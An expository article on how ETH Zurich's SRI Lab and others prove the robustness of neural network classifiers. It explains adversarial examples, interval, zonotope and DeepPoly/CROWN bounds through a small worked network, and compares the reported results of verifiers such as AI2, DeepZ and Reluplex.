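# Neural network verification and certified training at ETH Zurich's SRI Lab

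## What does it mean to prove a neural network robust?

Researchers in neural network verification try to prove mathematically that a trained network behaves acceptably on every input in a given set, which is usually infinite. The property they most often try to prove is robustness, which means that small changes to a correctly labeled picture do not change the network's label. Running the network on examples cannot prove this, because far too many inputs remain untried. A proof has to be based on the network's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what it computes.

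The Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab at ETH Zurich, led by Martin Vechev, is one of the groups that built up the field. Its work on neural networks began with *AI2* (2018), in which Timon Gehr, Matthew Mirman, Dana Drachsler-Cohen, Petar Tsankov, Swarat Chaudhuri and Vechev applied abstract interpretation, a method for proving facts about ordinary programs, to neural networks. Gagandeep Singh, then a doctoral student, and Markus Püschel joined for the systems that followed. Before AI2, *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) had described a verifier built at Stanford. The idea of tracking an interval for each neuron goes back at least to a 2010 paper by Pulina and Tacchella, which *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation* (Singh, Laurel and colleagues, 2025) credits alongside AI2.

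### A small network

These networks are chains of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Each output of an affine layer is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a constant, the bias. A nonlinear function separates consecutive affine layers. It is most often the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which computes max(0, v), so it keeps positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Without the ReLUs, the whole network would be a single affine function, and proofs about it would be easy. A classifier outputs a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score.

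Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, use an example small enough to work through by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, which one can think of as an image of two pixels, each anywhere between −1 and 1. The rest is a program of nine assignments:

- The first affine layer computes the sum x3 = x1 + x2 and the difference x4 = x1 − x2.
- A ReLU on each gives x5 = max(0, x3) and, likewise, x6 = max(0, x4).
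- The second affine layer again takes a sum, x7 = x5 + x6, and a difference, x8 = x5 − x6.
- Two more ReLUs give x9 = max(0, x7) and, likewise, x10 = max(0, x8).
- The output adds these two and a bias of 1, so that x11 = x9 + x10 + 1.

For the input (1, 1), the first layer gives x3 = 2 and x4 = 0, and the ReLUs leave both unchanged. The next layer gives x7 = 2 and x8 = 2, and the output x11 is 5. For (1, −1), the output is 3.

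This network is small enough that we can work out the exact range of x11 by hand. x5 and x6 are never negative, so neither is x7, and the ReLU that produces x9 has no effect. Therefore x11 = 1 + x5 + x6 + max(0, x5 − x6) = 1 + max(x5 + x6, 2·x5). The term 2·x5 is at most 4, since x1 + x2 is at most 2. The sum x5 + x6 always equals one of 0, x1 + x2, x1 − x2 or 2·x1, and none of these exceeds 2. So the range of x11 is [1, 5], with the minimum reached at (0, 0) and the maximum at (1, 1). No one can do this by hand for a network with thousands of ReLUs, but here it gives us an exact answer to check a verifier against.

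### Adversarial examples and the margin

Interest in robustness comes from the discovery by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, that a barely perceptible change to an image can make a network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error, and the same change could also fool a second network trained on different images. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, then gave a quick way to produce such inputs, now known as adversarial examples. In the standard illustration, which *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) also uses, a network labels a photograph of a panda correctly but gives a different answer for a copy that looks identical. Gehr and colleagues show a handwritten 0 that an undefended network reads as a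 9 after such an attack.

To prove that no such copy exists, one first has to say which copies count. The usual choice is a perturbation radius ε, the most that any single input value may change. All inputs within that limit form the ℓ∞ ball around the original x:

B(x, ε) = { x′ : |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every i }

The ball is a cube, despite its name, because each pixel may change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others. If pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness) in steps of 1/255, a radius of 2/255 lets each pixel move by up to two steps. The example network's input square is also such a ball, with centre (0, 0) and radius 1.

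Write f_k(x′) for the score of class k on the input x′, and y for the correct class. The margin is the correct class's lead over its closest rival:

margin(x′) = f_y(x′) − max over k ≠ y of f_k(x′)

The network is robust at x with radius ε if the lowest margin anywhere in the ball is positive. With ten classes, nine differences must all stay above zero over the whole ball. The original example network has a second output, x12 = x10, so the margin of its first class is x11 − x12 = x9 + 1. This margin is never below 1, so the first class has the higher output on the entire square.

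The definition applies to one input at a time, so a proof for one photograph of a car implies nothing about another. It doesn't cover a rotated image, or one in which a single pixel changes by more than ε, although researchers have defined other regions for such cases. It also doesn't require the network to be accurate. Singh and colleagues point out in their 2025 monograph that a classifier that gives every input the same class is perfectly robust.

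### Attack and verification

An attack searches the ball for an input with a negative margin. The standard attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeatedly steps in the direction that increases the network's error and moves the result back into the ball whenever it leaves. If the search succeeds, the network is not robust on that ball, and anyone can confirm this by running the network on the input and seeing the wrong label. If it fails, there may be no such input, or the search may have missed it. Singh, in *Safe and Robust Deep Learning*, a talk on the lab's early systems, likens attacks to testing. The history of early defences supports this comparison. Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) recall in *CTBENCH* that many of them held up only until someone designed an attack specifically against them.

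Testing every input is infeasible. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be 2^784 possible images.

A verifier is a program that aims to prove that the ball contains no violating input. It is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it decides every instance with either a proof or a counterexample. An incomplete verifier may return "unknown", even for a property that holds. Soundness is essential, but it is easy to achieve on its own, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. In practice, a sound verifier's usefulness depends on how often it succeeds and how long it takes.

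Two claims about the example network make this concrete:

- x11 is below 6 for every input in the square.
- x11 is below 5.25 for every input in the square.

Both claims are true, since the maximum is 5. (Each can also be written as a margin claim by adding a rival class with a constant score of 6, or of 5.25, and claiming that the rival always scores higher.) An attack that tries the four corners of the square finds outputs of 5, 3, 1 and 1. These outputs show that the maximum is at least 5, but they neither disprove nor prove either claim. A verifier instead computes an upper bound on the maximum. If that bound is 5.1, both claims follow. If it lies between 5.25 and 6, the verifier can prove the first claim but must return "unknown" for the second.

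### Three ways to count

These distinctions lead to three scores over a set of test images. Standard accuracy is the share of unperturbed images that the network classifies correctly. Empirical accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and that a verifier has proved robust at the given radius. Mao and colleagues measured all three at radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The table gives their percentages as counts per 100 test images for two networks, the first trained with MTL-IBP, a method for training networks intended to make their robustness easier to prove, and the second trained on PGD attacks.

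| Per 100 test images | MTL-IBP | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without perturbation | 79 | 89 |
| Still correct under attack | 68 | 72 |
| Correct and proved robust | 64 | about 0 |

For the first network, attacks succeed on 11 of the 79 correctly classified images, and the verifier proves robustness on 64. Neither an attack nor a proof has succeeded on the other four. The network is therefore robust on between 64 and 68 of every 100 images.

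By the same reasoning, the second network's robust accuracy can only be placed somewhere between about 0 and 72%. The lower bound is about 0 because the verifier failed to prove anything about this network. Mao and colleagues tried the first ten images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each, and obtained no proof for any of them. This doesn't show that the network is fragile, and it does better under attack than the first network.

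Certified accuracy thus depends on the verifier as well as on the network. Singh's talk gives the example of a small MNIST network that classifies 99 of 100 test images correctly. At a radius of 0.026, one of the lab's verifiers proved 21 percent of them robust, and a more precise one proved 44 percent. The more precise verifier took 151 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for the other.

### Why exact answers are expensive

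Katz and colleagues showed that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which is a reason not to expect a verifier that is both complete and fast on every network. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can check a proposed proof of a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the question. The NP-complete questions are the hardest in that class, in the sense that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every question in NP.

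The question is whether the region contains an input that violates the property. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired flaws in the original proof. Their version shows that the difficulty lies in finding which ReLUs pass their input through and which output 0 at a violating input. Once these choices are fixed, every layer is affine, and linear programming, a standard method for systems of linear inequalities, can search for a violating input in polynomial time.

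To show that the problem is as hard as anything in NP, they translate 3-SAT, a classic NP-complete puzzle, into a network. The puzzle is to set variables to true or false so that every clause in a list is true, where each clause offers three alternatives. In the network, 1 stands for true and 0 for false. A single ReLU handles each clause, since 1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c) is 0 if a, b and c are all 0, and 1 if at least one of them is 1. Because a network accepts any real number, another piece has to rule out all values except 0 and 1. The expression max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½ does this because it equals 0 only when x is 0 or 1. One of the flaws in the proof by Katz and colleagues was that the corresponding piece let other values through. An input that meets all these conditions exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Sälzer and Lange show that the problem remains NP-hard even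 for networks with one hidden layer and one output.

The result means that a polynomial-time method exists only if P = NP, and nobody knows one. It concerns the worst case and sets no other minimum running time. A crude method that goes through every on-off pattern of n ReLUs can take 2^n steps, but Katz and colleagues could ignore many of the ReLUs during their search. They proved several properties of prototype aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each.

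### Abstract interpretation

The ETH group started with the other option, giving up completeness for speed while keeping soundness. It used abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977 to prove facts about all possible runs of a program without running it. To apply this to a network, a verifier encloses the set of inputs in a simple geometric shape. It then pushes the shape through the network layer by layer, each time producing a new shape that contains every value the layer can output. Finally, it checks the property on the last shape. If the property holds for every point in that shape, it holds for every real output, because the shape contains them all.

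The family of shapes is the abstract domain, and the rule that carries a shape through one layer is an abstract transformer. A transformer is sound if it never loses a reachable value, though it may add values that no input produces. A chain of sound transformers is also sound, so a designer can work out each type of layer separately. But Singh and colleagues note in the monograph that the chain may not be as precise as possible for the whole computation, even when each transformer is as precise as possible for its own step.

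Gehr and colleagues give an example in which the choice of shape determines whether a claim can be proved. It uses the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2), and a function whose first output for a point (a, b) is 2a − b. The claim is that this output never falls below −2, which is true because the four values are −1, 1, −1 and 2. The smallest box that encloses the points has a between 0 and 2 and b between 1 and 3. This box also contains (0, 3), where 2a − b is −3, so an analysis using the box cannot prove the claim. A closer-fitting polygon can include the constraint b ≤ 2a + 1 as one of its edges, since all four points satisfy it. Rearranging the constraint gives 2a − b ≥ −1, which proves the claim.

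Boxes require much less computation than polygons and their higher-dimensional counterparts, and the gap widens with the number of neurons. Domains that work well for ordinary software did not transfer directly to neural networks. Loops are the traditional difficulty in analyzing programs. Most networks have no loops, but they apply a nonlinear function thousands of times, and each application can add a little slack to the enclosure. In the example network, any sound enclosure of x11 must reach up to at least 5. A verifier can still prove the first claim if the enclosure's upper bound exceeds 5 by less than 1, and the second if it exceeds 5 by less than 0.25.

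## How did AI2 and DeepZ turn program analysis into network verification?

AI2 and DeepZ both get their best practical results with zonotopes, a kind of symmetric polytope. Comparing zonotopes with the simplest shape, the box, helps explain why.

### Boxes

A box consists only of a lower and an upper bound for each neuron. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, so the analysis starts out exact. This method, known as interval bound propagation (IBP), later became the core of many training methods.

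For an affine layer with weight matrix W and bias b, it is convenient to describe the box by its centre μ and its radius r, which lists half the width of each interval. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives the rule in this form:

new centre = Wμ + b

new radius = |W| r

Here |W| is W with the minus signs removed. The centre goes through the layer like any other input. The radius is multiplied by |W| because the highest output comes from raising every input with a positive weight and lowering every input with a negative one. ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so [l, u] becomes [max(0, l), max(0, u)].

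In the example network, both inputs have centre 0 and radius 1, so x3 and x4 have centre 0 and radius 2. After the ReLUs, x5 and x6 lie in [0, 2]. Their sum x7 is therefore in [0, 4], and their difference x8 is in [−2, 2]. Then x9 is in [0, 4] and x10 is in [0, 2], so the box for x11 is [1, 7]. The true maximum is 5, but a bound of 7 doesn't prove that x11 is below 6.

Each step in this calculation is reasonable, but the box allows x7 to be 4 because it can't record how x5 and x6 are related. x7 can only be 4 if x5 and x6 are both 2, and x5 reaches 2 only at the input (1, 1), where x6 is 0.

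The same thing happens even without ReLUs. If we delete them from the example, the first two affine layers together compute 2·x1 and 2·x2, which lie in [−2, 2], but applying the box rule twice gives [−4, 4]. *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (2023) explains that going layer by layer takes the absolute values of the weight matrices before multiplying them, so terms with opposite signs can't cancel. Multiplying the matrices first and then taking absolute values gives the tightest box.

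### Zonotopes

A zonotope postpones the absolute values. It describes each neuron by a centre plus a weighted sum of noise symbols:

x = a0 + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + ap·ep

Each symbol e1, e2, … can take any value between −1 and 1, independently of the others. The range of x is therefore a0 plus or minus the sum of the absolute values of the other coefficients. Neurons can share symbols, which is how a zonotope represents dependencies between them. Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot described the domain in 2009, well before anyone applied it to neural networks.

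In the example, x1 = e1 and x2 = e2. The first layer gives x3 = e1 + e2 and x4 = e1 − e2. When these are added, the e2 terms cancel, leaving 2·e1 with the correct range [−2, 2]. In general, an affine layer turns the vector of centres v into Wv + b and the matrix of coefficients M into WM, as *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (2026) also states. The new zonotope contains exactly the points the layer can produce from the original one.

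Gehr and colleagues enclose the four points in the zonotope a = 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2, b = 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3. Then 2a − b = 0.5·e1 + e2 − 0.5·e3, which never falls below −2, as claimed earlier. The box only gave a lower bound of −3.

ReLU is harder because it bends the zonotope, and the result is usually no longer a zonotope. AI2 and DeepZ differ mainly in how they handle this.

### AI2: cutting and joining

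AI2 treats a network as a program with many if-statements. Gehr and colleagues rewrite the network as a conditional affine function, built from affine functions, case distinctions and composition. A ReLU on neuron i has two cases, because the vector stays the same if xi ≥ 0, and a matrix sets its i-th entry to zero if xi < 0. A convolutional layer, which slides the same small filter across an image, is an affine function with repeated weights, followed by ReLUs. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small block, so a block of four values needs four cases.

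After this rewriting, an abstract domain needs only three main operations: applying affine functions, intersecting a shape with a condition such as xi ≥ 0 (a "meet"), and enclosing two shapes in a single one (a "join"). For each ReLU, AI2 cuts the shape at xi = 0, flattens the negative part onto xi = 0 and joins the two pieces. Existing domains for software already had these operations, so AI2 could take boxes, zonotopes and polyhedra from a standard library. Polyhedra were too slow to be useful, taking several days even on the smallest networks.

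With zonotopes, both the meet and the join lose precision. A zonotope must be symmetric, but part of one generally isn't, so the meet returns a larger set than the true intersection. The join then has to cover the space between the two pieces. In one worked example by Gehr and colleagues, the final zonotope contains negative values for a neuron that has just gone through a ReLU.

AI2 can delay some of the joins by keeping a set of zonotopes instead of one. If it never joined them, the number of zonotopes could double at every ReLU, so the user sets a limit N. Above that limit, AI2 repeatedly merges the two zonotopes whose bounding boxes have the closest centres. With a larger N, AI2 takes longer but usually proves more.

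### What AI2 could prove

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, using ten images from each dataset. Their main experiments allowed every pixel with a value of at least 1 − δ to become brighter, independently of the others, and kept darker pixels fixed, instead of letting all pixels vary within an ℓ∞ ball. Six values of δ from 0.001 to 0.085 gave 60 properties per network. At the largest δ, only 84 of the 784 pixels in one image of an 8 could change, so these results provide little evidence about regions in which every pixel can change.

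On the largest fully connected networks, with nine layers of 200 neurons, AI2 proved 43 of the 60 properties on MNIST with zonotopes and 11 with boxes. On CIFAR-10, it proved 35 with zonotopes and 25 with boxes. Using sets of up to 64 zonotopes, it proved still more on the CIFAR-10 network at four values of δ. On a convolutional MNIST network, AI2 proved nothing with boxes at δ = 0.025 or above, but with zonotopes it proved 80 percent of the properties at both 0.025 and 0.045. It took at most a minute and a half per property on that network and up to an hour on the convolutional CIFAR-10 network.

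The comparison with Reluplex covered only the fully connected MNIST networks, because Reluplex did not support convolutions. Each tool had an hour per property. Up to 600 neurons, the two proved roughly the same properties, and Reluplex typically needed a few minutes. Beyond that they separated:

| MNIST network | AI2, up to 64 zonotopes | Reluplex |
|---|---|---|
| 6 layers of 200 neurons | 57 of 60 proved | 3 of 60 proved |
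| 9 layers of 200 neurons | 45 of 60 proved | 0 of 60 proved |

When Gehr and colleagues removed the time limit, Reluplex often ran for more than 24 hours on properties that AI2 had already proved. Reluplex also disproved some properties of the largest network and returned counterexamples, which the table does not show. AI2 could not do this and would have answered "unknown".

AI2 was more notable for the size of the networks it could handle. *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) calls it the first use of abstract interpretation to verify neural networks. That is a little generous, given Pulina and Tacchella's 2010 paper, but Gehr and colleagues note that the earlier method had succeeded only on a network with six neurons. AI2 handled convolutional networks with up to 53,000 neurons.

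The researchers also used AI2 to compare defences against attacks. For 20 MNIST images, they measured how far they could move each image in the direction of the fast attack by Goodfellow and colleagues with the label provably unchanged. The average distance was 0.026 for an undefended network, 0.031 and 0.042 for two early defences, and 0.209 for PGD training. However, these proofs cover only a line, which is a very small part of the ball of perturbations around each image.

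### DeepZ: one parallelogram per ReLU

Later in 2018, Singh, Gehr and colleagues introduced the verifier DeepZ in *Fast and Effective Robustness Certification*. They kept the zonotopes but replaced the cutting and joining, which they considered slow and imprecise, with a formula for handling each ReLU.

Suppose a ReLU's input x lies between l and u. If l is positive, the output is x, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. The zonotope represents both cases exactly. The difficult case is an unstable ReLU, where l < 0 < u. DeepZ encloses its graph between two parallel lines.

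The lower line is y = λx, which stays on or below the graph for any slope λ from 0 to 1. The upper line has to clear both ends of the graph, the points (l, 0) and (u, u). At the left end this requires a vertical gap of at least −λl between the lines, and at the right end a gap of at least (1 − λ)u. The first requirement grows with λ and the second shrinks, so the smallest gap that meets both comes where they are equal:

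λ = u / (u − l)

The gap is then −ul / (u − l). DeepZ takes the line halfway between the two and lets a new noise symbol cover the distance to either side:

y = λx + h + h·e_new, where h = −ul / (2(u − l))

The two lines and the bounds on x form a parallelogram, and this slope gives it the smallest possible area. The computation takes time proportional to the number of noise symbols and treats each ReLU in a layer separately, so the ReLUs can be processed in parallel.

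Choosing the smallest area is a sensible rule of thumb, but it doesn't guarantee the best final bound. Minimising the volume of the whole zonotope would take too much computation. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues explain that there is no best zonotope rule for an unstable ReLU. Two valid zonotopes can each exclude points that the other contains, and their intersection is generally not a zonotope.

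DeepZ has similar formulas for the smooth activation functions sigmoid and tanh. It also allows for rounding errors by storing each coefficient as a small interval and rounding the ends outwards, so the enclosure also covers what the computer's arithmetic might produce.

### The example again

Both x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2], so λ = ½ and h = ½. The ReLU rule gives:

- x5 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e3
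- x6 = 0.5 + 0.5·e1 − 0.5·e2 + 0.5·e4

In the next affine layer, e2 cancels from the sum and e1 from the difference:

- x7 = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4
- x8 = e2 + 0.5·e3 − 0.5·e4

According to its formula, x7 lies in [−1, 3]. The true values are never negative, but the zonotope doesn't rule out negative ones, so the analysis has to treat this ReLU as unstable too, with λ = ¾ and h = ⅜. For x8 the numbers are again ½ and ½. The output comes to:

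x11 = 2.625 + 0.75·e1 + 0.5·e2 + 0.625·e3 + 0.125·e4 + 0.375·e5 + 0.5·e6

The coefficients after the centre add up to 2.875, so the range is [−0.25, 5.5].

| Neuron | True range | Box | Zonotope |
|---|---|---|---|
| x5 and x6 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
| x7 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−1, 3] |
| x8 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x9 | [0, 2] | [0, 4] | [−0.75, 3] |
| x10 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [−1, 2] |
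| x11 | [1, 5] | [1, 7] | [−0.25, 5.5] |

The zonotope's upper bound of 5.5 proves that x11 is below 6, but not that it is below 5.25. Its lower bound is looser than the box's lower bound of 1, which is exact in this example. So neither domain is always better. A verifier that ran both analyses and kept the tighter bound at each end would get [1, 5.5].

Shared symbols also help with the margin, x11 − x12. Since x12 = x10, the two copies of x10 cancel, leaving x9 + 1. The zonotope's bounds show that this is at least 0.25, which proves that the first class scores higher on the whole square. The box analysis subtracts separate ranges, so its lower bound is 1 − 2 = −1, which is too low to prove the result. If someone first simplifies the margin to x9 + 1 by hand, the box analysis also proves it, with a lower bound of 1. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) makes the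 general point that one can always rewrite a network so that abstract interpretation loses a lot of precision on it.

### What DeepZ could prove

Singh and colleagues tested DeepZ on ℓ∞ balls around the first 100 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, with a limit of ten minutes per run. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, DeepZ was faster than AI2 and significantly more precise. It matched the precision of Fast-Lin, a verifier by Weng and colleagues based on linear approximations, and was up to 2.5 times faster. They didn't run Reluplex, and the AI2 paper's comparison with Reluplex used brightened pixels, so the two papers don't show how DeepZ compares with Reluplex. The SRI Lab now asks researchers to use its later tool ERAN, which includes DeepZ, as the baseline instead of AI2.

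The results on large networks were the most striking:

| Dataset | Hidden units | Radius ε | Proved robust | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.1 | 97% | 5 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.2 | 79% | 7 s |
| MNIST | 34,688 | 0.3 | 37% | 17 s |
| MNIST | 71,650 | 0.1 | 95% | 29 s |
| MNIST | 88,500 | 0.1 | 97% | 133 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 62,464 | 0.006 | 50% | 39 s |

All of these networks were trained with DiffAI to be easy to verify by abstract interpretation, so the table doesn't show that DeepZ could verify an arbitrary network of this size. DeepZ proved 95 percent of the properties for a PGD-trained MNIST network of 3,010 units, but at a radius of 0.04. On CIFAR-10, PGD training barely made the corresponding fully connected networks easier to verify, even at radii of 0.003 and below.

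The running times rise with the radius because a larger ball makes more ReLUs unstable, and each unstable ReLU adds a noise symbol that the analysis must track through every later layer. Researchers still use this construction. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) also adds one symbol per unstable ReLU, and *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) adapts DeepZ's rule to networks that repeat a computation until it converges.

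The negative values in the example come from the lower line, y = λx, which is below zero whenever x is. Setting λ to 0 would remove them, but the lines must be parallel, so the upper line would also become flat, at height u, giving the box rule again. DeepPoly, the lab's next verifier, lets the two lines have different slopes.

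## How does DeepPoly bound a network?

For every neuron, DeepPoly stores a linear lower bound, a linear upper bound, and two numbers, l and u, that enclose the neuron's value. The linear bounds may depend only on neurons earlier in the network. An affine layer needs no approximation, so both linear bounds for x7 in the example are x5 + x6.

This is a restricted kind of polyhedron. General polyhedra, which were too slow for AI2, can need exponentially many constraints as an analysis proceeds. Singh and colleagues allow exactly two linear constraints per neuron, so a network with n neurons needs at most 2n.

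### Two lines around a ReLU

If a ReLU's input x cannot change sign, DeepPoly handles it exactly, as DeepZ does. For an unstable ReLU, the upper bound is the line through the points (l, 0) and (u, u):

y ≤ u(x − l) / (u − l)

DeepZ uses the same upper line but a different lower one. For its lower bound, y = λx, DeepPoly considers only the two extreme slopes, 0 and 1. The region between the lines has area u(u − l)/2 when λ = 0 and −l(u − l)/2 when λ = 1. DeepPoly chooses the slope that gives the smaller area, which is 0 if u ≤ −l and 1 otherwise.

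DeepZ's parallelogram has area −ul, which is never smaller than the area of DeepPoly's region and equals it when u = −l. This is the case for the first two ReLUs in the example, which have inputs in [−2, 2], and all three areas are 4. DeepPoly's advantage there is that its lower line never goes below zero.

The tightest convex shape is a triangle that keeps both lower bounds, y ≥ 0 and y ≥ x, and has half the area of DeepZ's parallelogram. Singh and colleagues rejected it because a neuron that adds up p unstable ReLUs would have 2^p possible lower bounds (four for x7), one for each way of picking one of the two lines for every ReLU.

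Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped, bending upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. If the whole interval is to the right of zero, the straight line between the curve's endpoints lies below the curve and is the lower bound; if the interval is to the left, that line is the upper bound. DeepPoly draws every other lower bound from the left endpoint and every other upper bound from the right endpoint. Each of these lines has the smaller of the curve's slopes at the two endpoints. The curve is at least that steep everywhere in between, so neither line crosses it.

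DeepPoly bounds max pooling exactly if one input is certain to be the largest. Otherwise, it uses the input with the highest l as the lower bound and the highest u, a constant, as the upper bound. Because that constant doesn't depend on earlier neurons, max pooling can lose a lot of precision.

### Back-substitution on the example

The lines around a ReLU depend on its input bounds l and u, so DeepPoly needs tight bounds for every neuron that feeds a ReLU. It computes them by back-substitution. To bound a neuron from above, it starts with the neuron's linear upper bound and replaces each earlier neuron in that expression with its upper line if its coefficient is positive, or its lower line if negative. It repeats this until only the network's inputs remain, then substitutes each input's largest or smallest value, again depending on the sign of the coefficient.

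In the example, x3 and x4 lie in [−2, 2]. The two areas are equal and DeepPoly takes slope 0, so

0 ≤ x5 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1

0 ≤ x6 ≤ 0.5·x4 + 1

For x7, substitution gives

x7 = x5 + x6 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 0.5·x4 + 2 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Substituting back to the inputs gives a tighter bound because the two x2 terms cancel. Using the numerical bounds for x5 and x6 directly would have given 4, the same as the box bound. The lower bound for x7 is 0, so the next ReLU is stable and x9 equals x7 exactly. In DeepZ's analysis, this ReLU is not stable.

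For x8 = x5 − x6, the coefficient of x6 is negative, so the upper bound uses the lower line of x6, which is 0. That gives x8 ≤ 0.5·x3 + 1 ≤ 2, and in the same way x8 ≥ −2. The ReLU on x8 is therefore unstable, with 0 ≤ x10 ≤ 0.5·x8 + 1. The output is then:

x11 = x9 + x10 + 1

≤ x7 + 0.5·x8 + 2

= 1.5·x5 + 0.5·x6 + 2

≤ 0.75·x3 + 0.25·x4 + 4

= x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4

≤ 5.5

The lower bound is 1, so DeepPoly places x11 in [1, 5.5]. This proves that x11 is below 6, but not that it is below 5.25.

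All of the excess over the true maximum of 5 comes from one neuron, x6. At the input (1, 1), both x4 and x6 are 0, but the upper line allows x6 to be 1, and x6 has coefficient 0.5 in the bound. The other lines equal the functions they bound at this input.

Running the box and zonotope analyses side by side gave the same range for this output, so DeepPoly's only advantage here is that it needs one run instead of two. It gives a tighter lower bound than either on the margin, x11 − x12. Singh and colleagues add a neuron x13 = x11 − x12 and substitute backwards from it to get a lower bound of 1, which is the exact minimum. DeepZ's lower bound was 0.25 and the box analysis's was −1.

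### Why depth is expensive

Back-substituting a whole layer of neurons through one affine layer is a matrix multiplication, which takes about N³ operations if each layer has N neurons. DeepPoly has to start back-substitution again from every layer, because it needs that layer's l and u before it can draw the next set of lines. Layer 2 requires one multiplication, layer 3 requires two, and so on, for a total of 45 in a network with 10 affine layers and 190 in one with 20. For n layers, the number of operations grows as n²N³, compared with nN² for the box analysis.

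Linear programming could find the best l and u that the stored constraints allow, but it would need two runs for every neuron. In their 2025 monograph, Singh and colleagues write that back-substitution gives bounds of similar quality in practice and takes less time. A user can reduce the computation further by stopping the substitution after a few layers, or by doing it in full only for selected neurons, but both options give looser bounds.

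### CROWN

*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, late 2018) independently introduced almost the same method, called CROWN. Like DeepPoly, CROWN encloses each activation function between two lines, whose slopes may differ, and replaces neurons layer by layer according to the sign of their coefficients. The computation required grows at the same rate. The 2025 monograph, whose authors include each paper's first author, treats "DeepPoly/CROWN" as a single abstract domain.

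The papers pose the problem differently. Singh and colleagues fix a region and ask, in program-analysis terms, whether a property holds on it. Zhang and colleagues, who don't mention abstract domains, compute a lower bound on how far an attacker must move an input to change its label. They find this bound by binary search, raising the radius when the proof succeeds and lowering it when it fails. They also allow balls other than the ℓ∞ ball, such as the Euclidean (ℓ2) ball. Only the last step changes with the ball. For ℓ∞, it adds up the absolute values of the input coefficients and multiplies the sum by the radius. In the example, adding the constant term 4 gives (1 + 0.5)·1 + 4 = 5.5.

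CROWN builds on Fast-Lin, which, like DeepZ, requires the two lines to be parallel. Both groups improved on their earlier verifiers by letting the slopes differ. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons, Zhang and colleagues certified an average ℓ∞ radius of 0.00169 with CROWN, up from 0.00134 with Fast-Lin, while the time per image rose from 9 to 17 seconds.

CROWN also picks the lower slope by area, but unlike DeepPoly it uses slope 1 when the areas tie, as they do for both first-layer ReLUs in the example. With slope 1, the lower lines are x5 ≥ x3 and x6 ≥ x4, so x7 can fall to −2, and the range of x8 widens to [−3, 3]. The resulting bound is x11 ≤ 0.6·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 4.9, which is at most 6, so the proof that x11 is below 6 just fails. Exact ties should be rare in a trained network, so this difference is no reason to prefer DeepPoly. But the example shows that area is only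 a rough guide to the final bound, and later verifiers optimise the slopes instead.

### DeepPoly against AI2 and DeepZ

Singh and colleagues tested DeepPoly on the same test images as DeepZ, leaving out those the network misclassified. On an MNIST network with 610 hidden units, they ran it against AI2, Fast-Lin and DeepZ with one processor thread each. DeepPoly was the fastest and proved the most. The remaining comparisons are with DeepZ alone:

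| Network | Radius ε | DeepZ | DeepPoly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 1,810 units | 0.01 | 46% | 69% |
| MNIST, fully connected, 4,106 units | 0.01 | 58% | 79% |
| MNIST, sigmoid, 3,010 units | 0.03 | 23% | 80% |
| MNIST, tanh, 3,010 units | 0.015 | 1% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 7,178 units | 0.001 | 64% | 84% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | 0.2 | 79% | 78% |
| MNIST, convolutional, 34,688 units | 0.3 | 37% | 43% |
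| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 62,464 units | 0.008 | 33% | 40% |

The gains are largest on the sigmoid and tanh networks, where DeepZ proves far fewer properties as the radius grows. DeepPoly was also faster on the fully connected networks, by up to seven times on CIFAR-10. It proves more partly because tighter bounds leave fewer unstable ReLUs, which keeps the bounds in later layers tighter.

Results are more mixed for the convolutional networks in the table, which the researchers trained with DiffAI. DeepPoly took 61 to 331 seconds per image on them, compared with 7 to 46 for DeepZ, because zonotopes make better use of the many zero weights in a convolution. DeepPoly's success rate was also one percentage point lower than DeepZ's at a radius of 0.2, though it was higher at larger radii. The result at 0.2 contradicts Singh and colleagues' statement that DeepPoly was always more precise than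 its competitors on their benchmarks.

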